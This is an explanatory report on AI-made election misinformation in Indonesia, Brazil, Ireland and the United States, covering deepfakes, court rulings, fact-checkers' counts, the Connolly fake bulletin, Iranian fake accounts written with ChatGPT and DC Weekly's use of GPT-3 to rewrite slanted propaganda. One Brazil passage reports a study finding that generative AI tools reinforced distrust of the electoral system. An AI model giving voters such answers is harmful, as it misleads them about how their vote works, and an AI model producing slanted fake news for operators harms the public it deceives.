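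Indonesia had no specific rule on AI in campaigns in 2024. The 2017 election law barred candidates from attacking opponents, but officials could apply it to a deepfake only if they proved its makers had direct links to a campaign team. Laws on libel and disinformation covered other attacks. The election law expert Titi Anggraeni told Rayda that flattering fakes were harder to deal with because they defamed nobody. Campaign teams used the same argument to defend their AI makeovers, according to Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight deep fake elections*. In December 2023 the communications ministry asked AI companies to be mindful of possible harms, but only in a circular.

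Midjourney's guidelines barred political campaigning, but the avatar still appeared on billboards. iTnews Asia's *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia goes to the polls* reports that neither Midjourney nor Prabowo's campaign answered Reuters' questions.

Before the regional elections of November 2024, the ministry asked platforms for quicker ways to identify deepfakes, such as watermarks, and Mafindo extended its fact-checking with regional media, according to Rumah Pemilu's *The Parties have Prepared a Number of Steps to Handle Hoaxes*. In January 2025, the Constitutional Court ruled that candidates' campaign pictures must be genuine and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. The ruling restricts flattering images as well as attacks, though "excessive" is open to interpretation.

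### Why Indonesia may have entered the paper

The published claim that Indonesia's campaign "saw deepfakes" is correct, and the survey provides evidence that they reached people. Only material that politicians published openly can be firmly attributed. Buzzers worked together, but there is no evidence that AI agents coordinated them. The survey measured belief, not whether votes changed.

Schroeder and colleagues don't explain why they added Indonesia after the first preprint, so any reason is an inference. Maria Ressa may have suggested it. She became an author after the first preprint, and Rappler, which she runs, had covered Prabowo's avatar. They may also have wanted an example to support another addition, a demand that safeguards "cover parties, campaigns, and officeholders", since Indonesia illustrates the domestic use of AI better than Taiwan does. Or they may have wanted a longer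 list, which would also explain why they added the United States. If they were referring to the avatar, "deepfakes" was the wrong word, because the avatar was a cartoon.

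## What did AI misinformation amount to in Brazil's elections?

AI-made posts were a regular part of Brazil's general election in October 2026. Fact-checkers counted 1,423 of them between mid-August and the eve of the presidential runoff. Politicians and ordinary users seem to have published most of them separately, and the counts show no sign of AI agents working together. But Wilkins's Futurism story linking Brazil to the *Science* paper appeared in April 2026, so it must refer to something earlier.

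### Bots before generative AI

The study of Brazil that the preprint cites covers much simpler technology. In *Computational Propaganda in Brazil*, Arnaudo (2017) used press reports, interviews and earlier research to examine three political contests between 2014 and 2016. In the 2014 presidential race, bots supported both President Dilma Rousseff and her challenger, Aécio Neves. In the first 15 minutes of a television debate, tweets with hashtags about Neves and the debate tripled. Real supporters also post more during a debate, but hashtags supporting Rousseff grew far more slowly, which made automation more likely.

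In a leaked memo, Rousseff's party estimated that Neves's side had spent 10 million reais on bots. A rival's estimate deserves some suspicion, but the tools were certainly cheap. One website sold 10,000 Facebook likes for 90 reais. A campaign consultant told Arnaudo that one person in her campaign ran about 250 accounts that pushed the same messages into private WhatsApp groups and public networks.

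The clearest coordinated operation was in Rio de Janeiro's 2016 mayoral election. Researchers at the Federal University of Espírito Santo found 3,500 Twitter accounts that attacked the left-wing candidate, Marcelo Freixo, by repeating one phrase, often 100 or more times an hour. Freixo lost to Marcelo Crivella, who denied any connection to the accounts. Some campaigns that year also asked supporters to "donate" their Facebook profiles for three months so software could like and share posts in their names. A consultant thought the donated profiles had decided the result in many towns, but nobody compared those towns with others.

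Another experiment came closer to an AI persona, though without modern AI. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais invented a young journalist whose Twitter account posted and replied according to a fixed algorithm. The account gained nearly 2,000 followers and replies from several celebrities, so a fake person could evidently be accepted without a language model.

Arnaudo also collected more than 360,000 tweets in 2017 and picked out six accounts as likely bots. A detection tool gave them scores of only 27% to 67%, so the evidence is weak even for those six. Arnaudo concluded that it was very hard to prove automation or to connect bots to a campaign.

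### The local elections of 2024

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes the detailed rules for campaigns and judges disputes about them. It introduced its first rules on generative AI before the municipal elections of October 2024. According to a summary by TRE-MT, a regional electoral court, the rules ban deepfakes, require disclosure of AI in campaign material, limit chatbots that pose as real people, and set out liability for platforms.

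The fakes reported in that campaign included false audio, altered news clips and sexual deepfakes of women candidates. Asking only whether AI changed votes would miss some of the harm these deepfakes can do. A fake nude picture can humiliate a candidate or discourage other women from running, even if every voter knows it is fake.

AI-made content accounted for roughly 6% of the fact-checking agency Lupa's checks in 2024, if Lupa published about the same number of checks that year as in 2025. This estimate combines two reported figures. Such content made up 25% of Lupa's checks in 2025, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), and Lupa found 308% more of it that year than in 2024, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The estimate covers all subjects, so the share among election claims could have been higher or lower.

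### How the 2026 rules worked

More than 158 million Brazilians could vote in the October 2026 general election, which a guide for journalists from ITS Rio, a technology institute, describes as the country's first with mass use of generative AI. Brazil's electoral court (TSE) updated its rules in March through Resolution 23.755/2026, which amends the 2019 resolution on campaign advertising, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Inteligência Artifical nas Eleições*. *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) outlines a deepfake ban, mandatory labels, a 72-hour blackout and new duties for platforms.

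For a single post, the rules worked roughly like this:

1. If a campaign used AI to make or alter the material, it had to say so.
2. The post was a deepfake if AI or similar technology had produced something with a degree of realism that reproduced or altered a person's image, voice or expression. The person could be alive, dead or fictitious.
3. If a deepfake also counted as electoral propaganda, the ban applied. The 2024 text of the rules made clear that the consent of the person shown was no excuse.
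4. The blackout added a stricter period around the vote.
5. Platforms could be liable if they failed in their own duties against disinformation.
6. A candidate who broke the deepfake ban risked losing the candidacy or, after the election, the seat. That penalty also dates from the 2024 text.

The definition in the second step comes from *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026). It would cover the video of the dead president Suharto that Golkar published in Indonesia, but probably not Prabowo's cartoon, which was not realistic. It includes fictitious people, so it could also cover an AI persona with a lifelike face or voice. It would not cover one that only wrote text, although the limits on chatbots might still apply.

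### The Bolsonaro avatar

The most discussed AI video of the campaign came from a major party, the Liberal Party (PL), whose candidate, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, was challenging President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, known as Lula. At the party's convention in São Paulo in July, an AI-made version of the senator's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, urged the audience to welcome his son "to open arms" and support his candidacy. The real Jair Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt and was under a ban on communication, which the avatar helped to get around, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*.

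Probably few people in the hall thought Bolsonaro was really speaking to them, so the case raised the question of whether the ban applied even without deceit (Santos, 2026, *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake*). On 25 August the court's deputy chief justice, André Mendonça, proposed a legal test for AI in campaigns. The judges were still divided when Ribeiro (2026) described the proposal in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*.

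A week later the court voted 4–3 not to punish the senator. *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the majority did not consider the video a political advertisement for the public, because it was for a private event before the candidacy was official. The judges settled the case on the third step above, so they did not need to decide whether anyone had been fooled.

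This reasoning left a loophole, because anyone can film a screen at a private event and post the video, though the loophole was narrower once the official campaign began. The decision could also affect more than 50 other cases. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026), these included fake endorsements and polls that never took place. Both can mislead voters more directly than an avatar of a man they know is in prison.

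### What the monitors counted

Two groups published running totals. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of the research organisations Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, covered the months before the official campaign. Lupa covered the campaign through its VigIA project.

| Monitor | Period in 2026 | AI posts | Deepfakes | No AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatório IA nas Eleições | 1 January to 16 August | 413 | 81% | Nearly two-thirds |
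| Lupa | 16 to 26 August | 282 | Most | At least 37, all on official accounts |
| Lupa | 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 554 (60%) | 549 (60%) |
| Lupa | 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | No figure | 54% |

These counts cover all AI posts, many of which were not misinformation. The Observatório classified 250 of its 413 posts as satire and 163 as disinformation. Since 81% were deepfakes and about 60% were satire, at least two in five were both. A realistic fake of Lula may be meant as a joke, but some people who see it without a label will take it seriously.

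Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) gives the number of deepfakes in Lupa's total, and The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) gives the latest total. Lupa's count grew by about 19 posts a day between 27 August and 28 September. It grew at the same rate from then until 24 October, even though that period included the first round of voting and the final days before the runoff. One would expect more political posts of every kind in those weeks. Perhaps Lupa's staff could check only about 19 a day, in which case the total reflects their capacity as much as the amount of AI content online.

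Labels became more common. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reports that 371 of the first 920 posts, or about 40%, had a label. About 56% of the 503 later posts must have had one for the overall share to reach 46% by the eve of the runoff. The increase may be partly due to pressure from the court or the platforms, but it could also reflect a change in the kind of posts Lupa found.

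Lula was the main target in both groups' counts. The Observatório found 112 posts that altered Lula's image or voice in a disparaging way, compared with 57 for Flávio Bolsonaro. In its first eleven days, Lupa found 115 fakes of Lula and 56 of Flávio Bolsonaro. The groups used separate samples and both found a ratio of about two to one, so the ratio is unlikely to be an accident of one group's search terms.

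None of these totals measures how many people saw the content. Lupa recorded 202 misleading posts on Facebook and 62 on Instagram in those eleven days, according to Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026). The platform figures are hard to interpret because monitors can easily search public Facebook posts but can't see most WhatsApp messages.

### Coordinated operations or separate acts?

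Most of the identified publishers were ordinary people. Balduino reports that anonymous users published most of the disinformation and unlabeled AI material before the campaign. Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) also attributes a large part of Lupa's 920 posts to ordinary users. An anonymous account can belong to a paid operator, so this doesn't prove that the posts were spontaneous.

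Politicians published a smaller share, and their posts are easy to attribute because they used their own accounts. Flávio Bolsonaro came first in the Observatório's list of candidates who misused AI, with 13 posts. The PL deputy Mário Frias had ten, and Romeu Zema, a presidential candidate for the Novo party, had five. Among parties, the PL had 28 posts and Lula's Workers' Party (PT) had four. The four PL politicians on the list published 29 posts, so the party's total of 28 cannot include all of them. During the first eleven days of the campaign, Lupa found 37 unlabeled AI posts on the official accounts of candidates and parties, 13% of the AI posts it had identified.

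The PL's lead suggests that its politicians were more willing than others to break the rules. They could have been following a shared strategy or copying what worked for their colleagues. To determine which, an investigator would need evidence such as identical files appearing on many accounts at once, a common supplier or internal messages. Neither monitor's totals include such evidence.

Orr Bueno (2026), in *'Digital Armies' and Disinformation*, is more pessimistic and presents Brazil as a testing ground for information warfare. The totals cannot rule this out, because the monitors classified individual posts rather than links between accounts. But the public evidence of coordination is weaker for 2026 than for Rio in 2016, when 3,500 accounts repeated the same phrase. This doesn't show that there was less coordination in 2026, since AI can hide such repetition.

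Avatars of fake political analysts were probably the closest thing to AI personas in the campaign. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, mentions them alongside false claims about the reliability of the vote and technical errors by social media companies that hurt campaigns. Viewers may come to trust an invented analyst's face and role, but those features alone don't make such avatars a swarm.

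Chatbots could mislead voters without anyone running an influence operation. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reports that the research centre InternetLab tested how generative AI tools responded to requests about the 2026 election and found that they had reinforced distrust of the electoral system. The test covered only the tools' responses, so it doesn't show how many voters made such requests or believed what they were told.

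Lula won the runoff on 25 October. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to have the vote annulled. One complaint was about a real Supreme Court decision to extend polling hours, so the dispute over the result did not depend on a deepfake. False claims about the voting system may still have made some people more willing to believe the election was unfair.

### Does the court have too much power?

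It is unclear how many AI posts the court had removed, or how quickly. The best indication of its workload is that at least 50 cases were pending on 1 September. Lupa had found 282 AI posts by 26 August, so most may never have reached a judge, though one case can involve several posts. A court that rules on posts one at a time could hardly keep up with that many.

Critics think the TSE already does too much. Their main objection is that it both writes the rules on political speech and decides who has broken them. In a document on the legal site Migalhas, electoral lawyers also argued that the 2024 rules confused generative AI with deepfakes and should specify more exactly which conduct they covered. When the rules are vague, a campaign can't be sure whether a joke or a retouched photograph is legal until a judge decides. Members of the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law had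 joined a working group that proposed changes to three articles.

The avatar case supports this complaint, because the seven judges still needed a definition of a deepfake after the video had been shown, and then split almost evenly. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, pointed out the awkward result that the court defined a deepfake and then let off the best-known one. Still, the court ruled in favour of the speaker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it punishes whatever it can.

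A stronger example of the court's power had no clear connection to AI. On the eve of the runoff, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reported that the court had barred Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of about $20,000 for each one. An order about future posts can deter people from saying true things, because they can't be certain how a judge will rule, and tighter wording in the AI rules wouldn't change that.

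The court's defenders emphasise prevention. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques argued that generative AI had made the court's work harder and that the court needed preventive measures against deepfakes and voter manipulation (Coutinho, 2026, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*). The best argument for this position is that if a fake appears two days before a vote, a judgment a month later may punish its maker but can't give voters accurate information in time.

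The TSE also tried to share the work. In July it signed agreements with platforms, and its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, called for a clear division of responsibilities (TSE, *Eleições 2026*, 2026). In August it set up a council of experts from ten fields to advise him on disinformation and AI (TSE, 2026). Outside advice may improve the rules, but the judges still make the decisions, so the objection to one body having both roles remains.

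### Which Brazilian elections could the press coverage mean?

Wilkins's phrase "AI-driven misinformation" best fits the 2024 municipal elections. They were Brazil's most recent completed elections when the story appeared, generative tools were widely available by then, and the reported fakes included audio and video of candidates. The phrase fits the October 2022 general election less well because that election took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, though some AI tools for altering video already existed.

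The bots that Arnaudo studied fit the *Science* paper's passage on older online manipulation, but it would be misleading to call them "AI-driven" when they repeated one phrase. The Observatório's count of AI posts about the 2026 race begins in January, so such posts were also circulating by April, but no election had yet taken place that year. The story cannot have referred to the Bolsonaro avatar or Lupa's 1,423 posts, because they came months later.

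## What did AI misinformation amount to in Ireland's elections?

Ireland's best-known case is a deepfake news bulletin that showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate for president, pulling out of the race. It appeared on the evening of 21 October 2025, three days before the election, and got tens of thousands of views. Nobody has identified its maker, and Connolly won easily. Most of the campaign's other AI material was cruder, and much of it urged people to spoil their votes.

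Any account that places the video in Ireland's local elections is wrong. According to the *Post Electoral Event Review* (2026) by Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, the local elections took place on 7 June 2024, the general election on 29 November 2024 and the presidential election on 24 October 2025. Wilkins, whose story linked Ireland to the *Science* paper, wrote only of "Irish elections" and probably had this video in mind.

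### From posting to removal

The clip imitated the Nine O'Clock News of RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret" while someone in a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine". A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's main rival, Heather Humphreys of the Fine Gael party, would become president automatically.

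The video came from a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI", and a YouTube channel with almost the same name also carried it. RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* reports that it circulated during the final television debate, but Culloty (2025) says in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* that it appeared afterwards. Art O'Leary, who heads the Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his team spotted it at 10.30 pm and contacted Meta, Facebook's owner, before midnight. Meta had suspended the account by the time people got up, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*.

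O'Leary also said that the commission caught the video within minutes of its appearance. That is hard to reconcile with The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), which reports that the video was live for almost 12 hours. Twelve hours from 10.30 pm would be mid-morning, so if Meta acted before most people were up, the clip had probably been online for some hours when the commission noticed it. The Irish Times also reports that Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company, so it is unclear whose message prompted the removal.

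YouTube was slower to act. The channel there was still active on Wednesday morning, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, and YouTube closed it for impersonation later that day. RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation* reported that X left copies up and said it was labelling them "manipulated media".

Connolly called the video "a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" and made a formal complaint to the Electoral Commission. Her campaign also asked the platforms to preserve metadata that might help identify the makers. The commission could do little because it had no power to investigate. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted Meta and reminded it of its duties under European law.

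### 30,000 views or 160,000?

The Irish Times reports that the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports more than 160,000 views for the same video. The larger number is probably the total for a series of fake bulletins, which would explain both figures. Briefly's *Catherine Connolly files complaint to Electoral Commission over viral AI deepfake videos* quotes a news report that "a series" of such videos reached 160,000 views over several days, though Briefly only aggregates other outlets' stories.

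Neither figure covers copies in private messages or on X, where the video also had tens of thousands of views, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. Some commenters seem to have believed the video, while others dismissed it as fake.

Connolly won about 63% of the valid vote, against 29% for Humphreys and 7% for Jim Gavin, who had stopped campaigning but was still on the ballot. In a poll published five days before the video appeared, the three had 38%, 20% and 5%. Among respondents who named one of them, the shares were 60%, 32% and 8%, so Connolly did slightly better in the election than in the poll.

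Turnout was 45.8%, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. It might have dropped if many people had believed that the election had been cancelled. Some voters may still have stayed at home because of the video, but too few to show in these figures.

### Who made it?

O'Leary told the committee he did not know where the video came from. The best clues are in the video itself and in earlier posts from the same account.

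Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at Dublin City University, told RTÉ that the deepfake's maker had mixed real footage with AI-generated scenes and accurately copied the broadcaster's graphics and studio. Deepfakes often mispronounce Irish names, but this one pronounced them correctly. O'Brien took this as a sign that the maker knew Irish politics and media well and came from Ireland. That is a reasonable guess, though a foreign operator could have hired an Irish person or copied the pronunciation from real bulletins.

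The account's earlier videos also point to a domestic dispute. On 17 October it posted a fake results programme in which 56% of the ballots were spoiled and an imitation RTÉ presenter called the exclusion of independent candidates undemocratic. Several people had failed to get onto the ballot that autumn, including the conservative activist Maria Steen, and some voters were planning to spoil their ballots in protest. According to The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media*, the page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", but anyone who received the clip without the page would have missed that disclaimer.

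In the Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?*, the technology writer Liz Carolan considered four motives: swinging the result, spreading distrust, advertising a deepfake maker's skills and making a joke. She thought the first was less likely because it was hard to see which candidate would gain. The disclaimer fits a joke or a protest, but the bulletin was made with enough care that the other motives can't be ruled out.

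There is little evidence that a network of fake accounts worked together to spread the Connolly clip, and nobody has reported one. Ciarán O'Connor of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism and disinformation, told RTÉ that the group behind the channel had been making AI videos for weeks and that an X account with similar videos seemed to have disappeared in September. But one person or a few friends could run a Facebook page, a YouTube channel and an X account.

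### Spoiled votes, a borrowed crowd and a scam

Almost all the AI-generated political images that The Journal saw during the campaign promoted vote spoiling. In videos on YouTube, TikTok and X, attractive computer-generated women said spoiling a vote was the only way to restore democracy. Other AI-generated content showed Connolly in Soviet military fatigues, Humphreys in a Nazi uniform, or government leaders under arrest. These are insults or satire, and few viewers would have mistaken them for news.

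On 3 October someone posted a picture on X of a large crowd behind a banner with the hashtag #spoilthevote, and said in the replies that they had made it with AI. The picture still deceived people. The next day a Facebook page with 59,000 followers, Lawyers for Justice Ireland, used it to counter photographs of a poorly attended protest.

About 13% of the ballots were invalid, compared with roughly 1% in 2018. The AI videos were part of the campaign that produced this result, as were ordinary posts and real anger about the nominations, and no study has separated their effects. If AI content measurably influenced this election, it more likely affected the number of invalid ballots than the contest between Connolly and Humphreys.

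In September, fraudsters also cloned the face and voice of Humphreys, a presidential candidate, to promote fake investments, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Uses Irish Presidential Candidate's Likeness to Promote Fraudulent Investments* (2025). They were after people's savings, so the case should be counted as AI fraud rather than election interference.

### What the researchers flagged

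The only count of AI items comes from the Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of disinformation researchers. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) describes 177 posts and accounts that the branch reported to platforms between late September and 4 November 2025. Of these, 26 (15%) were AI-generated election content. The platforms acted on half of the AI items, by removing or labelling them or banning an account.

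| Platform | AI items reported | Acted on | Other election disinformation reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| TikTok | 10 | 5 | 30 | 12 |
| Instagram | 3 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 85 | 13 |

YouTube acted on eight of nine AI items but on none of 13 other false or misleading ones. This may be because a moderator can label a video as synthetic without judging whether its message is true. The label is lost when somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

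The 15% is AI's share of the posts the researchers reported, not of all election falsehoods. They reported only posts that seemed to break a platform's own rules, could not see into closed groups they hadn't joined, and had no such reporting channel to X. They found that most of the AI content was poorly made, with strange voices or unnatural movement, so the Connolly video was an exception.

Much of the false material could have been made without AI. On Facebook, for instance, someone invented a quotation in which a High Court judge questioned whether the nomination process was constitutional. The researchers reported six versions of the claim to Meta along with a fact-check, and Meta left them all up.

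There is much less evidence from 2024. Before the general election that November, the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok had approved advertisements containing false information, including a claim that people needed proof of Covid vaccination to vote. The Irish Examiner article that reports this, *Electoral disinformation powers unlikely to be in place for presidential election*, does not mention AI. Carolan called the Connolly video the country's "first sophisticated electoral deepfake", which suggests that there was nothing like it in the local or general elections of 2024.

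### Russia, China and four Iranian accounts

In the spring of 2026, ISD published two studies of foreign activity aimed at Ireland. Neither mentions the Connolly video, although O'Connor worked on both studies and had commented on the video at the time. If ISD had traced the video to a foreign state, it would presumably have said so in these studies.

*Foreign actors and foreign influence* (O'Connor, Manzi and Wilson, 2026) examined posts about migration and the presidential election in 2025, and found that foreign influence operations seemed to have had limited impact. The pro-Kremlin Pravda websites presented the election as more evidence that an elite ignored the public. Chay Bowes, an Irish reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT with more than 270,000 followers on X, attacked the "crooked Irish political establishment" and later promoted Connolly. Bowes did this under his own name,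 and the study does not report that AI was used in the Russian material.

Only ten of the 871 posts from China's state-controlled accounts mentioned the election, and all ten reported the result or Connolly's inauguration. A Chinese state page on Facebook published in Irish, apparently using machine translation, but mostly about China.

AI had a clearer role in the Iranian operation. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) examines four X accounts that posed as young people in Belfast, with names such as Eoin O'Reilly and Niamh McDonagh. All four were created on 16 August 2024, and together they had posted 5,405 times by 4 February 2026. About a quarter of the posts concerned Ireland, often in support of Irish reunification, and about half concerned Palestine, Israel or Iran.

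OpenAI had found that the operators asked ChatGPT in Persian for batches of comments in English and Spanish, which they posted through fake accounts. OpenAI and researchers at Clemson University linked the four accounts to Storm-2035, an operation affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. X's data supported this link, showing that the accounts connected through Android apps in Iran or "Western Asia". The evidence for who was behind these accounts is far stronger than the evidence for who was behind the Connolly video.

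The accounts clearly worked together. On 14 July 2025, 45 of their 50 posts followed one template, with the same three hashtags and complaint about American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. They also added the hashtag of a Turkish television drama to more than 2,000 posts in the hope of reaching its fans. Their posts still got very little engagement.

O'Connor and colleagues found only seven posts about the election from these accounts. The posts supported Connolly or reported her victory, and none made a false claim about the integrity of the vote. The study dates all seven between 26 October and 30 November, after the polls had closed, so they can't have influenced the vote, although its summary describes posts "before and after" the election. Five were reposts of the Sinn Féin leader Mary Lou McDonald, so AI could have written at most two. One of those two called Connolly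 an "MP", a title the Irish parliament doesn't use.

### What the law required

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections. One measure it lists is putting prominent labels on realistic deepfakes. But the Act regulates platforms' systems rather than individual posts, so it set no deadline for Meta to remove the Connolly video. Meta took the video down under its own rules against impersonation.

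The channel O'Brien and Culloty used to report posts was also voluntary for platforms. It belongs to an EU code of conduct on disinformation, which X left in 2023. Participating platforms promised to review reports quickly but did not have to act on them. They acted much more consistently on content that Irish law banned outright. It is illegal to share a picture of a marked ballot before polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all 49 such items the researchers reported.

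Part 5 of Ireland's Electoral Reform Act 2022 might have helped, because it would let the Electoral Commission investigate disinformation and compel social media companies to deal with it. But concerns at the European Commission delayed these powers, and they were still not in force after the election, according to the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide*. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), the lawyer Jane Bourke also called it "a challenge" to bring meaningful legal action over deepfake videos under Irish law.

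In November 2025 the media regulator was still evaluating how the platforms had responded. Its chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, said in RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* that it would send its findings to the European Commission, which is responsible for enforcement. It is unclear whether the Commission acted on them. Ireland must hold its next general election by November 2029, according to The Irish Times' *AI likely to be used to organise and undermine next general election* (2025).

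## What is known of the United States and of fabricated news outlets?

An American political consultant was responsible for the best-documented AI fake of the 2024 US campaign. Russian operatives also made deepfakes, though one of their most widely seen videos was faked without AI. The evidence on Russia's fabricated news outlets is better, because researchers obtained almost everything one of them published, both before and after its operators began using AI.

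### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at 5,000 to 25,000.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he had ordered the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted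 Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Because Kramer confessed, the attribution is stronger than for almost any other fake of 2024. The call's effect is unknown. Some people may have stayed home because of it, but Biden won the primary easily even as a write-in candidate, so a few thousand calls could hardly have changed the result.

### Russian videos in 2024

Shortly before the November election, a man in a video posed as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, and falsely accused him of misconduct. The video reportedly reached millions of people, and US intelligence tied it and three similar fakes to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that often uses false whistleblowers.

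Later analysis found that the Walz video was a "cheap fake", an impersonation made without AI, according to the AI Incident Database. Early reports had called it a deepfake. The database still lists it as Incident 824, much as the OECD's monitor lists the Amit Shah clip from India.

Microsoft linked Storm-1516 to another staged video, in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. The story appeared on the website of KBSF-TV, a nonexistent San Francisco television station. Microsoft also reported a Russian video that used AI to make Harris seem to insult Donald Trump. That video and the robocall are enough to support the *Science* article's claim that the US campaign "saw deepfakes".

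The main legal response to the Russian operations was financial sanctions. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation it accused of working for Russian military intelligence. According to the Treasury, the centre ran its own AI server, maintained at least 100 fake news sites and manipulated a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Sanctions don't require a trial, so no court has tested that evidence.

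### How a planted story reaches real people

A made-up story on an unknown website will normally attract few readers. Russian operators therefore pass it through several hands until its origin is hard to see, a process that researchers call narrative laundering. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, divide it into three steps:

1. Placement: the operators invent a story and put it online, for example as a whistleblower's video or an article on a fabricated news outlet.
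2. Layering: accounts under their control and influencers they have hired repeat the story to communities that are likely to believe it.
3. Integration: ordinary users, politicians or journalists pass it on without knowing where it came from.

DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet, helped launder more than a dozen false stories this way, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

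The method is older than the web. The Soviet story that AIDS was an American weapon began with a letter in an Indian newspaper from a supposed American scientist, and the KGB then cited the letter as a source. The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, recalls that Russia placed articles in real news sites under a false persona in 2016. In 2020 Russia recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it funnelled money to prominent right-leaning influencers in the United States.

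### What AI changed at DC Weekly

Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of DC Weekly to support their claim that AI increases the output of propaganda without making it less credible. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and three Clemson researchers, including Linvill and Warren, published the study in PNAS Nexus in 2025. Its title, *Generative Propaganda*, is also the title of the unrelated study of deepfakes and promotional AI described earlier. The researchers downloaded DC Weekly's articles before the BBC and Clemson exposed the site in December 2023, so its operators had little reason to delete any beforehand. The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

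The stories indicate that the operators adopted AI on 20 September 2023. Before then, the researchers could trace every story to an article elsewhere, mostly on the hyper-partisan site The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text and replaced the original outlet's name. From 20 September the wording was new, but many stories had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere the same day. One story from that first day also contained a leftover note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

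Other leftover notes revealed parts of the instructions. Some described a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or a slant in favour of Trump and against Biden. Others scored a source article's importance, for example as 75, with a short explanation. The operators presumably used the scores to choose which articles to rewrite, either automatically or with an editor making the final choice.

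After the switch to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that drop. Including the two slow months would have made the increase look larger. They could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as the operators receiving more money or hiring more people.

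The range of topics is harder to measure. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that sorted the text into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article, *p*, belonged to each one. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

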